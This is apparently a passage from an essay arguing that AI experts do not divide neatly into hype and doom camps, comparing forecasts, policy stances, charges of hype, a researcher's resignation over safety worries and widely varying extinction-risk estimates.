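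In their new statement, Kapoor and colleagues say that AI could transform society and that slow-moving people and organisations will hold back its effects. They treat these as separate questions, whereas the story of camps combines them. They think many heads of AI companies accept only the first claim, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they regard alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, as only one of many defences.

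The other statement came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its forecasters wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

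The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration this large by November. They want a pause or a substantial slowdown because they think companies aren't on track to make such a system safe.

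The two groups disagree greatly about speed, but less than one might expect about what to do. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and others (2025) list positions that both groups share, including keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, making developers more transparent, requiring independent audits, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored.

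Ege Erdil, a researcher who studies AI and economic growth, combines views from both sides differently. His timeline is slower than the AI Futures Project's, but he is far bolder than the typical economist about AI's economic effects. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid cycle of AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. According to Karger and colleagues, he and Besiroglu wrote in 2024 that AI able to replace human labour broadly would have about an even chance of causing explosive economic growth by 2100.

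Earlier in 2026, Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. People can evidently change their forecasts a lot within a year, which is hard to explain if they get their dates from a camp.

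Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of an AI takeover next year at 10%, fits the alarmed camp better than anyone else here. Yet he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

Dario Amodei is alarmed too, but he doesn't favor the strictest policies. He has said that powerful AI is one or two years away and that laws should begin by requiring transparency, so that governments have evidence before they impose binding rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this approach "dangerously naive" given his own timetable, because governments move slowly. Amodei answers that detailed rules written too early could turn into "safety theater", so the two sides could disagree about policy even if they agreed completely about speed and danger.

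Skeptics also differ among themselves. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began in the 1950s as a way to sell a research proposal. The term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text. If there is no single thing called AI, a date for human-level AI means little. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, think AI is a general-purpose technology with great potential. Audrey Watters, a critic of technology in education, rejects even their label in her November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026).

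Comparing these people in pairs shows how often they agree on one question and split on the next:

| Pair | Close on | Far apart on |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues; Lifland and colleagues | AI could transform society and shouldn't improve itself unmonitored | How much institutions will slow its effects, and whether to pause |
| Erdil; the average economist | Superhuman AI is possible but unlikely within a few years | Whether it would make economic growth explode |
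| Amodei; Lifland and colleagues | Extremely capable AI may be very near, and is dangerous | Whether to begin with transparency or a slowdown |
| Bender; Kapoor and colleagues | People shouldn't treat AI as a new kind of being | Whether AI is a transformative technology |

These people are prominent because of their views, so we can't tell from them how common such mixtures are. But the claim that experts divide into camps is based mostly on prominent people, and it doesn't describe even them very well.

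### Three different charges of hype

Critics use "hype" for at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that companies overstate what AI can do, that they overstate how soon it will change the economy, and that their warnings of disaster are a form of advertising.

The case that companies overstate abilities is strongest when nobody else can check a demonstration. In May 2026, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questioned a claim of this kind and argued for independent evaluation. Bender's objection to the term "artificial intelligence" is also persuasive here. If the public thinks of AI as one thing, a success in protein research can lend credibility to software that supposedly tells from a photograph whether someone is a criminal.

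Some advertising for AI is false, but that doesn't mean AI is weak. A company can exaggerate a particular product while the field as a whole moves faster than people expect. Most forecasts about AI in mathematics and programming that can be checked so far were too low, and mathematicians can check an AI's proof without relying on the company's claims.

The second charge, about the speed of economic change, has better support. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expects unemployment of 6% in 2030, well below the 10–20% that Amodei has warned of. No group in the study by Karger and colleagues forecast growth anywhere near the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. The economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

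Evidence from the job market is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found similar declines but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI.

Those who expect faster change can reply that past technologies couldn't do research. If AI automated both production and invention, new ideas would produce more wealth, which would pay for more AI and still more ideas. In some economic models, this makes growth accelerate without any obvious limit. Karger and colleagues also suspect that their participants relied too much on historical figures, because the survey displayed them prominently. The range around the medians is also wide. The economists' combined forecast for 2050, assuming rapid progress, gives about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45%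 of adults will be working or looking for work. Confident predictions of upheaval within a few years are hype, but that doesn't show that upheaval won't come.

The third charge is about motives. When companies warn that their products could end the world, they also tell investors that the products are extraordinarily powerful, and they keep building them. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that utopian promises and fear of rogue machine minds both rest on bad metaphors, which direct public concern at the wrong problems and distort the law. On this view, even a sincere warning can do harm.

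Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is evidence against the view that the warnings are all marketing. Coxon left in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. In his resignation post, which had more than 115 million views within about a day, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

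Coxon isn't a perfectly disinterested witness, since he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His evidence is also narrower than many people assumed. Mills reports that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that pressure to race would make it do so later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing on. But he gave up other shares, which makes it less likely that his warning was meant to advertise a company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was correct.

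The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July gave up less. They asked for tools to pace AI research because companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and several of Anthropic's founders.

A critic can fairly object that signing asked little of the signatories, since the request doesn't commit any company to slow down and gives executives a reason to carry on until governments act. Still, asking for the power to delay one's own product would be strange marketing. Some of the personal comments go well beyond the shared text. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called for coordination to slow it.

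The statement also begins with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". Over a thousand people who build AI signed a text that contains both this hope and the warning, so it is hard to sort them into those who are enthusiastic and those who are alarmed.

Coxon's lost shares and the employees' signatures are evidence of what these people believe, but weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

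### What is true in the story of camps

Field's two outlooks are real tendencies, and people who hold them often come from different professional circles. Safety researchers tend to know one another through fellowships, forums and a few funders, and they read work that most machine learning researchers have barely heard of. When asked whether we can always turn AIs off, they gave an average rating more than 1.4 points lower than either academics or industry researchers did.

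Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that there is no easy middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. But misunderstanding can't fully explain the disagreement, since the participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

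Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differ enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Expressed as odds, Yampolskiy's figure is nearly ten thousand times LeCun's upper limit, a gap too large for differences in wording to explain.

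But these are some of the field's most outspoken people, and the median researcher's estimate of 5% lies between theirs. The camps look more like small groups at the ends of a broad range than two halves of a profession. Public debate makes them seem larger because an estimate of 99% or zero is easier to quote than "perhaps 5%, and I'm not sure". Morris worries that such exaggerated positions are making it harder for the public to learn what AI is and does.

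### Hype or danger?

A technology can be both oversold and dangerous, so nobody has to choose between believing in hype and danger. An unreliable system can hurt people because someone trusted an exaggerated claim about it. That is how Bender can reject nearly everything AI companies promise and still regard their products as harmful. A highly capable system brings different dangers, which remain even if its makers exaggerate their sales forecasts.

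Some policies make sense under several views of the future. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) considers whether AI could hollow out jobs, change them gradually or create new ones, and argues that governments should start preparing now whichever is right. Similarly, independent audits would help skeptics expose false advertising and help worried researchers detect dangerous abilities.

Other policies do require a choice, and a pause is the clearest example. Irving supports one now, and argues that by the time experts settle their disagreements, it will be too late to change course. If he is right about the danger, delaying a pause could be fatal. But if Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions will slow AI's effects anyway, a pause might postpone large benefits for little gain in safety.

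People can make that choice without joining a camp, by judging how likely each outcome is and how bad each mistake would be. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% might disagree about pausing today. Both could still want governments to have the tools that the 1,171 employees asked for, since neither can be sure that a slowdown won't become necessary.
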